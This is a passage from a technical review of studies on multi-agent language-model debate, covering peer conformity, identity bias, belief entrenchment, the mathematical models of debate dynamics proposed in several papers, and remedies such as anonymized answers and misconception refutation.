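| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

In the first two conditions, three peers gave the same wrong answer, and the fourth gave either a different wrong answer or the right one. Having one correct peer helped, but only by about eight points. An agent that sees only a list of letters has no arguments to weigh, so unless it solves the problem again, it can do little more than count how many peers chose each answer. Counting helps when most peers are right but misleads the agent when they share a mistake.

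Counting peers' answers is especially harmful when one agent is right and all the others are wrong, because that agent's answer is the one the group most needs. In the actual debates, agents with the right answer and three peers who agreed switched to a wrong answer only 6.3% of the time after seeing the others' answers, compared with 68.4% for agents with the right answer and no support. When the unsupported agents also read the others' reasoning, 95.9% switched, although this figure comes from only 98 cases.

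GPT-4o agents were somewhat more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support. When agents saw only their peers' answers, those that were wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 33.1% of the time, while those that were right switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. The gap stayed between eight and nine points, so the reasoning made agents more likely to follow their peers but not noticeably better at choosing when to do so.

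### How agents respond to bad reasons

In another experiment, the researchers tested how agents respond to arguments for a wrong answer. They told an agent in the prompt that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it a single peer with a wrong one. The peer either stated its answer, insisted it was correct, added empty text about how well the answer suited the question, or gave a plausible but false argument specific to the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

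| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and empty text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and a specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The specific argument misled all three models the most. Empty text had much less consistent effects. Compared with a bare claim, it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer, made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, and hardly affected Qwen3-Plus. With different materials, even GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer only two percentage points more often after empty text than after a bare claim. DeepSeek's response is arguably the most sensible, since a peer that writes two paragraphs without giving a relevant reason probably doesn't have one.

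Hao and colleagues drew the 500 cases from questions on which reading peers' reasoning appeared to have misled GPT-4o before, so the percentages don't describe ordinary debates. This selection also makes the comparison between GPT-4o and the other two models unfair. The specific arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the empty text, so length may explain part of their effect. In nearly half the cases, the "previous answer" in the prompt wasn't the one GPT-4o had given.

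A broader test produced much lower figures. It used 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both begun with the right answer. Each model then saw three peers give the same wrong answer and one give the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. Many of the 14,055 cases presumably involved easy questions, where a model has little reason to doubt itself. Agents seem most open to influence when they are unsure of their first answers.

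### Telling agents not to conform

The obvious remedy is to tell agents not to change an answer merely because others disagree. Hao and colleagues added this instruction, telling agents to switch only if they could find a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong. They used it in the 20% of cases where a statistical model rated GPT-4o most likely to follow a peer, based on information such as how many peers shared the answer.

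Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points in this group, but corrections fell by about 2.1 points, and accuracy didn't measurably improve. The statistical model was fairly good at predicting which agents would follow a peer, but much worse at predicting which would be misled.

The same instruction worked well when the researchers used the answer key to apply it only to agents that were right. Among those at the highest risk of being misled, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. A real system has no answer key, so it can't select agents this way.

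The agents' own confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. GPT-4o rated its confidence at 99.5 out of 100 on average when it was right and 97.2 when it was wrong.

### Three ways for a group of small models to fail

The GPT-4o agents exchanged answers only once. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied longer debates among ten copies of a smaller model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. They used two tests: GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with larger, less common ones, and MMLU-Hard, their selection of exam questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning.

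They compared debate with two controls. In self-correction, agents revised their answers twice without seeing other agents' answers. In the unrelated-text condition, they read other agents' reasoning about different problems. This second control tests whether debate's effect depends on what the peers wrote about the problem or just on a lot of extra text in the prompt. All three procedures ended with a vote.

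| Test and model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
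| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens per question as self-correction, and nearly all of the extra tokens were text the agents had to read. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better when it read reasoning about unrelated problems than when it read reasoning about the problem it was solving. The unrelated text may have contained useful calculation methods, but the relevant text should have too.

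On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent given a larger output limit and told to work carefully scored 66.7%, the same as ten self-correcting agents, while using fewer tokens (619).

Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways for a debate to fail. In the first, which they call sycophantic conformity, agents give up their own reasoning for the most common answer. Their main evidence is a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%, which Qwen reached on MMLU-Hard. But the rate appears to count every agent whose answer matches the previous majority, including those that already held that answer. Before any exchange, 87.2% of Qwen's agents on average agreed with their team's most common answer. When the agents were given unrelated text, they had no relevant majority to follow, yet Qwen's rate was still 25.4%, about what chance would produce on questions with four options.

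The change in agreement is better evidence of conformity. On GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Both procedures began with the same first answers, so reading the other agents' responses made the agents agree more, but it did not make them more accurate.

The second kind of failure, contextual fragility, affected Ministral on GSM-Hard. In the last round, agents with a right answer lost it 70.0% of the time, while agents with a wrong answer corrected it only 10.7% of the time. Conformity alone can't explain this, because it would have drawn the agents toward a shared wrong answer, and they agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after self-correction (55.2%). Ministral also did much worse with unrelated text than with self-correction, which suggests that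 the extra text itself disrupted its reasoning.

A limit on answer length can produce a similar effect. In a first run of MMLU-Hard with a 350-token limit, Ministral's debaters wrote such long responses that 82.2% ended without a readable answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced debate's disadvantage against self-correction from 26.3 points to 3.3. The GSM-Hard results still used the 350-token limit, but almost all of those answers were readable.

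In the third kind of failure, consensus collapse, at least one agent has the right answer but the group still chooses a wrong one. When Ministral agents debated GSM-Hard questions, at least one agent ended with the right answer on 53.0% of them, but the group was right on only 20.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this 32.3-point difference the oracle gap, because an oracle that always recognized the right answer would close it.

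However, the gap is a misleading measure of the harm debate does. On MMLU-Hard, it was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models. Llama's gap was 41.7 points after self-correction and 24.3 after debate. Ten varied guesses at a four-option question will often include the right answer by luck. Debate narrows the gap partly by eliminating right answers. For Llama, at least one agent was right on 89.3% of the questions after self-correction and on 69.3% after debate. A better way of choosing among the final answers would therefore have a right answer available on more questions if the agents never talked.

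Stronger models varied in how they responded to debate. In a smaller test on GSM-Hard, ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with self-correction. The copies agreed almost completely after the first exchange, and the second changed no group answers. Debate raised the MMLU-Hard score of Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, from 86% with an initial vote to 90%, compared with 87% with self-correction. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered its score from 73% to 72%. These results come from only 100 questions per test, but they show that the small models' failures need not apply to models trained to reason.

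### Whose answer is it?

The usual debate prompt tells an agent which answer is its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), from the same team as *Debate or Vote*, tested whether this matters. The study ran debates among five copies of a model in which each agent saw only one peer. For cases where the agent and its peer had given different answers, the paper defines conformity as the share in which the agent then gives the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it repeats its own. In the remaining cases, it gives a third answer.

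On professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%. Both agents were copies of the same model, so neither answer was more likely to be right on average. An agent that judged the answers only by their content should have chosen its own about as often as its peer's.

The remedy is to remove the labels that tell the agent which answer is its own. The standard prompt introduces one response as the agent's most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymized prompt lists them as two numbered opinions in random order. Nothing else about the debate has to change, and the model needs no further training. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the peer's answer 51.2% of the time and its own 48.8%.

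The difference between the two prompts gives a measure called the Identity Bias Coefficient:

(conformity − obstinacy) with labels − (conformity − obstinacy) without labels

For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the coefficient is (0.800 − 0.192) − (0.512 − 0.488), or 0.584. A positive coefficient means that the labels push an agent toward its peer's answer, and a negative one means that they push it toward its own. Agents can reconsider their answers with either prompt, so the subtraction should remove much of that effect. Choi and colleagues found a positive coefficient in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. The two exceptions were Mistral-7B on the medical questions and on GSM8K.

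In one example, a seven-month-old baby still has diarrhea after an intestinal infection. A Llama-3.1-8B agent correctly blamed a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer argued that the baby couldn't tolerate the lactose in cow's milk formula, which supports the same diagnosis, but then selected fructose intolerance. With labels, the first agent reworked the case, reached the right answer, mentioned its peer's point about lactose, and then chose fructose intolerance. It kept the right answer when there were no labels.

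Removing the labels reduced harmful changes more than corrections in most cases. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rates of harmful changes and corrections fell by 64.3% and 14.9%, respectively. But overall accuracy stayed about the same for the three models that Choi and colleagues checked. Their mathematical model of debate predicts this, because hiding the source of an answer gives the agents no new evidence about which answer is right. Agents also agree from the start on many questions, and the labels make little difference in those cases.

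Making agents anonymous may have a drawback, because they can't tell which peer is an expert. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, agents followed a peer whose instructions described it as a doctor less often than one described as a general assistant, even on medical questions. Hiding the labels reduced both rates by a third. But the "doctor" was the same model with a different description and was no more accurate than the assistant, so the test can't show what happens when one agent knows more.

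The bias also varies within a single model. It was stronger in the second round than in the first. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was weaker when an agent faced four disagreeing peers than when it faced one.

### When there is no right answer

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that newer models rarely give up their opinions in a discussion, even though agents readily defer on exam questions. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some groups consisted of three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three different GPT-5.6 models, and some of Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

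Before each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to test the other agent's position and avoid easy agreement, or no instruction about tone. Qian then measured the debate's effect in five ways.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| How strongly the agent reports agreeing with the message it is answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies with friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% with hostile ones |
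| How much agreement an outside model finds in the text of the reply | Same rating as the agent's own in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Whether the agent switches to another survey option after a message | A switch in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
| The probability that the model assigns to the option it already holds | Average change from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling |
| Whether the agent's last choice matches its first | The same option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

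Tone therefore strongly affected how much agreement the agents expressed, but the agents seldom changed their choices. A reader who judged the debates by their language would see consensus in the friendly ones and serious disagreement in some of the hostile ones, even though the agents' positions were nearly the same.

Agents rarely switched answers, and when they did, they usually conceded openly to a peer. When a peer had mildly disagreed with an agent and the agent then reported strong agreement with the peer, the agent switched in every sampled case in groups that used only GPT-5.6 models and in 55% of cases in mixed groups. Each type of group had only 16 to 20 such concessions. When the agent continued to disagree, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

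An objection can also weaken an agent's support for its own argument without changing its choice. Qian asked the two models with downloadable weights to rate their earlier positions from 1 to 7, either after a peer's message or after neutral filler of similar length. In exchanges where both sides mildly disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the peer's message. Inkling's averages hardly differed, at 6.97 and 6.84.

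Qian also tested whether agents would change their answers more often if they faced stronger opposition. In some mixed two-agent debates, one agent received a private instruction to argue against the other's central conclusion. With this instruction, the other agent expressed mild disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7%, but changed its choice in 7.7%, up from 6.4%.

Opinions are likely to be more stable than factual answers, because a person can give up one argument for an opinion and still have others, while a mistake in a calculation rules out the result. In the debate about university education, both agents completely disagreed with the claim that it matters more for boys. Terra objected to Inkling's claims that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and kept its choice without contradicting itself.

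Agents may also have had little to teach each other. In one of the debates that changed an agent's choice, its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent hadn't considered. Qian suggests that such contributions are rare when all agents work from the same prompt.

These experiments also differ in which cases they included. Hao and colleagues retested only questions on which the agents had disagreed, and Choi and colleagues counted only disagreements between an agent and its peer. Qian counted all exchanges, including those between agents that already shared an opinion. Without any instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 64.7% to 92.4% of replies, which left them little reason to switch.

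GPT-4o's rate of changed answers is also much lower when all questions are counted. It changed about 2,630 answers after the full exchange, which is about 11% of all 24,500 answers if it would have kept all its answers to the undisputed questions. This is still more than the 3.4% to 7.8% of choices that changed in Qian's debates, but the difference is far smaller than the original figure of 50.6% suggests.

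The studies also used different models. Qian's agents reasoned before replying. Qwen3-8B does too, and it changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers per round in Bertalanič and Fortuna's factual tests. To find out how much the lack of a right answer matters, researchers would have to run the same models on questions with and without a right answer and compare only the cases in which the agents disagreed at the start.

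## Why does debate strengthen the answer agents already favour?

Copies of one model usually lean toward the same answer before they debate, and each copy then tends to treat the others' agreement as further support for it. This helps when the favored answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. Two simple mathematical models of this process seem to contradict each other. In one, debate leaves an agent's expected chance of being right unchanged, while in the other, an answer that starts with more than half the support gains more in every round. In experiments with games that have a known winning strategy, favored answers gained support whether or not they were right, but the formula proposed to explain this fits the data only loosely.

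### Belief as a set of counts

Choi and colleagues built a model of debate to explain why it rarely beat a vote on their benchmarks. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. In every round, the agent reads all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

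Suppose that five identical agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, and that each starts with a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6, so three of the five answers should be right on average. Adding three to one count and two to the other gives 6 to 4, which is again 0.6. The same happens with any other numbers. If the right answer has a of the n counts and the agent reads N answers, its expected share afterward is

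(a + N × a/n) / (n + N) = a/n

Actual rounds vary around this expectation. If all five answers are right, the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. In this example, belief rises with probability 0.34 and falls with probability 0.32, but the falls are slightly larger on average, so the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

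An agent's belief doesn't improve on average because the answers it reads are random draws from the belief it already holds, so they add no information about the truth. The agent still counts them as evidence, which makes its belief harder to change. Five wrong answers would lower a belief of 3 to 2 in favour of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.3, but they would lower a belief of 6 to 4 only to 0.4.

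Choi and colleagues relate this to Pólya's urn, a process in which someone repeatedly draws a colored ball and returns it with another of the same color. An early run of one color has a lasting effect. In the same way, a single debate can lock in an answer that happened to be popular in the first round, even if the average over many debates doesn't change.

A vote taken after such a debate is slightly less accurate than one taken before it. In the example, a vote among the five agents is right with probability 0.683 on their first answers and 0.667 after one exchange. All five agents have read the same answers and shifted in the same direction, so their mistakes are less independent.

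### Assumptions and evidence

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, and so does an agent that reads only its own answers. Agents arranged in a line generally don't. Suppose three agents in a line each start with one count for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Each reads itself and its neighbors, and only the agent at the left end answers correctly. Their beliefs in the right answer become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, from left to right. In the next round, the right-end agent's belief should rise because its neighbor is more likely to answer correctly than it is, while the left-end agent's belief should fall. Individual beliefs can also drift in a team of different models, but the team's pooled belief stays constant on average if everyone reads everyone and all agents start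 with the same total count.

To test the theory, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five individual agents over five rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy barely changed on professional medicine (80.2% in both the first and last rounds) or HellaSwag (79.0% to 78.7%), and rose slightly on CommonsenseQA. But it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, so the description of the curves as essentially flat doesn't fit those two benchmarks.

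The curves may also leave out the largest change. On arithmetic, Qwen's curve starts at 54.0%, although single agents scored 81.4% in the main experiment. In the paper's notation, round 1 comes after the first exchange, so accuracy seems to have fallen by 27 points during that exchange.

A more direct check by Choi and colleagues supports the theory. They ran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before that round. The two differed by at most 2.3 points across six comparisons, three each for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. However, these agents saw only some of the others' answers, and the proof doesn't strictly hold in that case.

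Accuracy does rise in other debates. In Ferreira and colleagues' large test, corrections outnumbered harmful changes. Real agents can notice a mistake or follow a good argument, and a theoretical model that only counts answers leaves out both abilities.

### How to make right answers count for more

If debate has no built-in tendency toward the truth, its designers have to add one. Choi and colleagues first tried an oracle, a program with access to the answer key. Once an agent gave the right answer, the program locked that answer in for the remaining rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, this raised average accuracy across the seven benchmarks to 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a vote.

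The rule depends on an answer key, which no real system has. Agents with wrong answers get another try in every round, while correct answers are kept. Under this rule, an agent guessing at random on four-option questions would be right 82% of the time after one initial answer and five further tries, so the result isn't evidence that the agents argue well.

They also tested two rules that use the majority in place of the answer key. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. This scored 75.2% after five rounds. Under the second, an agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise writes a new one. This scored 75.8%. Both rules did better than ordinary debate, but neither matched a vote with no debate. Almost all of the gain from keeping majority answers came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where the vote was very accurate and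 ordinary debate had lowered accuracy. The rule preserves the majority's answer whether it is right or wrong.

Confidence could also help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, extended the counting model so that a confident answer adds more to the count than a hesitant one. They prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises if right answers tend to come with more confidence. In the earlier example, the expected belief would rise from 0.6 to about 0.68 in one round if every right answer counted double, but fall to about 0.51 if every wrong answer did.

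The gain depends on how much more confident agents are in right answers than in wrong ones. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Weighting in proportion to these ratings would raise the belief of 0.6 only to about 0.603. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence other agents state.

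They also had a program sample ten answers and start the debate with five chosen to be as different as possible. With this selection, at least one of the five was right on 91.0% of questions for Qwen, up from 79.2%, and on 90.3% for Llama, up from 74.2%. In the theory, this improves the debate's starting chances but adds no drift toward the truth afterward. Another drawback is that rare answers take places that would otherwise go to the most common answer, which may be right. On the full MMLU, debates with varied starts scored 74.3% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama, both about two points below a vote.

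With both changes, Llama scored 35.2% on the science questions of GPQA, which Zhu and colleagues had kept out of the training. Ordinary debate scored 31.6% and a vote 29.0%. But Llama scored 35.0% after training that ignored confidence and rewarded it for picking the best of several answers. Qwen scored 36.1% with the confidence training and 35.3% without it. Most of the gain on GPQA therefore seems to come from learning to choose between answers.

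Two other extensions change what an agent does with the answers it reads. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the agent's own critique of the discussion to the counts, and belief drifts toward the right answer if the critique favors it. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a leader controls the reasoning and the other agents send it criticism, so the agents no longer influence each other equally. Unequal influence alone does not guarantee better answers, since a leader can also drift toward a mistake, and the proof of improvement needs further assumptions.

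### When popularity settles disagreements

Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, propose a model in which debate does have a direction. They consider pairs of agents and assume that an answer's power to persuade depends on how popular it was before the debate. If p(t) is the probability that an agent gives a certain answer in round t, then

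p(t+1) = p(t)² + 2p(t)(1 − p(t))p(0)

The first term is the probability that both agents already give the answer. The rest covers cases where only one does. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(t)(1 − p(t)), and the pair then settles on the answer with probability p(0), its popularity at the start.

If two agents each give an answer with probability 0.6, both give it with probability 0.36, and only one does with probability 0.48. They settle 0.6 of those disagreements in its favor, which adds 0.288 and raises the answer's probability to 0.648. Two more rounds at the same rate raise it to 0.694 and then 0.736. Over the same three rounds, an answer that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.352, 0.306 and 0.264.

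Rearranging the formula shows why 0.5 is the dividing line:

p(t+1) − p(t) = p(t)(1 − p(t))(2p(0) − 1)

The first two factors on the right are positive whenever agents still disagree, so the direction depends only on the last one. An answer that starts above one half keeps rising toward 1, one that starts below keeps falling toward 0, and one that starts at exactly one half stays there. Whether the answer is correct plays no part. (*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* also predicts a tipping point, but one that depends on how strongly agents conform.)

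With more than two answers, the formula's probabilities no longer add up to 1. If three answers start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it gives 0.352, 0.216 and 0.216 after one round, a total of only 0.784. When two agents disagree, the formula sets each answer's chance of winning equal to its share of all initial support, which leaves the third answer's share unassigned. Dividing by the combined support of the two competing answers would fix this, and the leading answer would then rise from 0.4 to 0.434 instead of falling. The threshold of one half is therefore reliable only for a choice between two answers. With several, an answer may only need to be more popular than its rivals to gain support.

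### The Nim experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with games in which winning moves can be calculated. In one version of Nim, players take one to three objects from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. In a sample debate with five objects left, one agent correctly argued for taking one, because leaving four puts the opponent in a losing position. The other argued for taking two, which lets the opponent take the remaining three and win, and the agents settled on that move.

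The main test used Fibonacci Nim, which also has a single pile. The first player can take any number of stones short of the whole pile, and after that each player can take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The researchers sampled a model's answers repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 to measure how strongly it favored each move. They picked positions in which one move was clearly the favorite, ran three rounds of debate between copies of the model, and measured that move's share of the answers again.

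The published results cover 24 positions, six for each of four models, sorted by whether the favourite was the best move. Each share in the table is an average over three positions.

| Model | Wrong favorite, before | After | Right favorite, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 78.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.7% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
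| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.5% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The favorite's share rose in 21 of the 24 positions and stayed the same in the other three. Small samples make each estimate uncertain by 7 to 10 points, but chance can't plausibly explain such a one-sided result. Choosing positions with a strong favorite should have lowered the later shares, because unusually high first measurements tend to be followed by lower ones. Oh and colleagues call the effect belief entrenchment. An earlier version of the work, *When Debate Fails*, called it bias reinforcement, where "bias" means a preference for particular moves, not a prejudice about people.

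The division of favorites into right and wrong is less certain. In an example elsewhere in the paper, the researchers approve of a first move that takes 7 stones from a pile of 20. This leaves 13, and the opponent, who may then take up to 14, can win immediately. The researchers also criticize an answer that takes 2, which is a winning move. If similar mistakes affected the 24 positions, some favorites could be misclassified. The overall finding would still hold, since both right and wrong favorites gained support.

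Oh and colleagues report an average error of −2.5% for the formula, but this understates how far its predictions miss, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. When run for three rounds from the 24 published starting values, the formula has an average absolute error of about 9 points and a maximum of 20, while the favorites gained only 11 points on average. It predicts that one favorite would rise from 75% to 95%, but that favorite's share didn't change. Two others that started at 52.5% reached 75%, when the formula predicts about 56%. Although sampling error accounts for some of these misses, the data support the direction of the effect much better than they support this equation.

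The experiment also lacks a control in which agents reconsider without reading one another's answers, so some of the entrenchment could come from each agent seeing its own earlier answer. *Martingale Score* (2025) makes this plausible. Its score measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which that belief then moves. Under the martingale property, a rational thinker's beliefs shouldn't move predictably, because someone who expects further thought to make them more confident should already be more confident. GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models all tended to reinforce their initial beliefs when reasoning about forecasts, online arguments and reviews of research papers. In forecasting, where the outcomes are known, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy.

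### How accuracy can stay flat while beliefs harden

Average accuracy can stay flat even as agents become entrenched. A hypothetical benchmark, which comes from neither paper, has two questions with two options each. The right answer starts at 0.6 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. After three rounds under Oh and colleagues' formula, it stands at 0.736 on the first and 0.264 on the second. Average accuracy is 0.5 at the start and after every round. Someone who looked only at the average would miss that the agents had become more certain of the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to the other.

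Whether debate raises average accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If agents start with a 0.6 chance of being right on three questions and 0.4 on a fourth, average accuracy rises from 55% to about 62%. With the proportions reversed, it falls from 45% to about 38%. Entrenchment therefore improves accuracy on a benchmark where the model usually favours the right answer, but voting also boosts the favoured answer and doesn't require a debate.

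The two models still make different predictions about a single question. If agents start at 0.6 and researchers run the same debate hundreds of times, the counting model predicts that the debates will end at 0.6 on average, with some above and some below. The pairwise formula predicts 0.736 after three rounds. Choi and colleagues reran individual rounds but reported averages over a whole benchmark, which can't show which model is right. Oh and colleagues measured individual positions and found that the favored answers gained support. This is evidence against the counting model for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 playing Nim, but not necessarily for Qwen2.5-7B answering a medical question.

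### Shared misconceptions

Neither model explains why agents initially prefer a wrong answer. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) trace the problem to shared misunderstandings, which often arise because the agents learned from the same data. In their example, agents answering a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" correctly connect it with West Virginia but treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place. They all give the wrong answer, and none can correct the others because they all share the misunderstanding.

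In their theory, an agent first infers what idea lies behind the question and the other agents' responses. They call this idea a latent concept. The agent then answers from the concept alone. The weight it gives a concept is

initial weight × fit with the question × fit with response 1 × … × fit with response n

Suppose the initial weights and the question together favor the right concept by 4 to 1, but each response from another agent fits a wrong concept twice as well as the right one. After two such responses, the concepts are level at 4 to 4. After five, the wrong concept leads by 32 to 4, and the probability of the right one has fallen from 0.8 to 0.11. In the counting model, where wrong answers add up instead of multiplying, five of them would turn 4 to 1 into 4 to 6 and leave the right answer at 0.4.

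GPT-4o seems to combine its peers' answers more by multiplying their weights than by counting them. If agents counted answers, each additional correct peer would raise an agent's accuracy by the same amount. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with four peers, the second correct peer helped far more than the first. Multiplying weights would be expected to produce this slow and then steep rise, although following the majority would produce a similar pattern.

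Estornell and Liu prove three results about debates of this kind.

- If all agents are identical, the probability that the most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Adding more copies makes the debate more static.
- If many responses point to the same concept, that concept alone determines the next response as their number grows. The repeated message drowns out the remaining responses and even the question.
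- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the agents' average accuracy in the final round. An agent has a misconception, by their definition, if a wrong concept seems to explain more than half of the questions on a topic better than the true one does.

The first two results describe what happens as numbers approach infinity, while the experiments mostly use six agents. The result about misconceptions compares teams with more and fewer misled agents, not a team's accuracy before and after debate, so it can't show that debate makes the misconception worse. A team with more misled agents would also choose the wrong answer more often if it voted without any discussion.

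In experiments, Estornell and Liu had agents read 11 responses and varied how many of them gave a particular answer. In all the models they tested, agents were more likely to repeat that answer when more of the responses contained it. Debate also improved accuracy less when the agents' first responses were more alike, except on arithmetic, where the measure of similarity works poorly.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) extends the explanation to single agents. On this account, a leading question from a user makes some concepts seem more likely than others before the agent starts to reason, and confident messages from a majority of its peers have much the same effect.

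### Removing or correcting repeated errors

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to what agents read between rounds. Quality pruning keeps the responses most relevant to the question. Diversity pruning then keeps those that differ most from one another, so a common answer appears less often. Finally, in misconception refutation, a language model lists the errors in each remaining response and rewrites it with as few changes as possible. Nobody can observe latent concepts directly, so a program compares the texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

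Each change comes with a proof that it helps, but the proofs assume much of what a skeptic would question. The proof for refutation assumes that a corrected response is closer to the truth, but a correcting model that shares the debaters' misconception may leave the error in place or add another. The proof for quality pruning assumes that relevance is a sign of correctness, although a response about the right song can still name the wrong state.

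In tests with six agents and ten rounds, the full combination usually beat ordinary debate. GPT-3.5's score rose from 74% to 79% on MMLU, from 88% to 93% on arithmetic, and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-3-8B's score on arithmetic rose from 33% to 48%. Mistral-7B gained one point on MMLU and lost one on arithmetic.

Separate tests of the three changes suggest that most of the benefit comes from correcting errors. Refutation alone brought arithmetic scores to 49% for Llama-3-8B and 92% for GPT-3.5. Diversity pruning alone often lowered scores, taking Mistral from 65% to 58% on MMLU and GPT-3.5 from 63% to 58% on TruthfulQA, where a single agent scored 61%. Keeping unusual responses helps only if some of them are right, and selecting for difference can discard a correct consensus.

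The comparison doesn't include an independent vote, and refutation requires extra model calls for every response, so we can't tell whether the same computation would have achieved more with additional samples or with agents that checked their own work. Oh and colleagues' remedy is to have agents write themselves different instructions before they debate.

### When to expect correction, no change or entrenchment

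The theories make different assumptions about how agents influence one another, so they also differ on when a debate should help.

| Assumption | Correction | No change | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents add up answers | Right answers carry more weight, or agents are less likely to give them up | Identical agents read everyone and count all answers equally (no change on average) | A chance majority in an early round locks in one answer, with no general tendency toward right or wrong |
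| Popularity settles disagreements between two answers | The right answer starts above one half, so strengthening the favorite also corrects the minority | Both answers start at exactly one half | The wrong answer starts above one half |
| Agents infer a concept from the question and all responses | Few agents share the misconception, or something removes or corrects their responses before others read them | So many identical agents take part that the leading concept no longer changes | Many responses express the same wrong concept |

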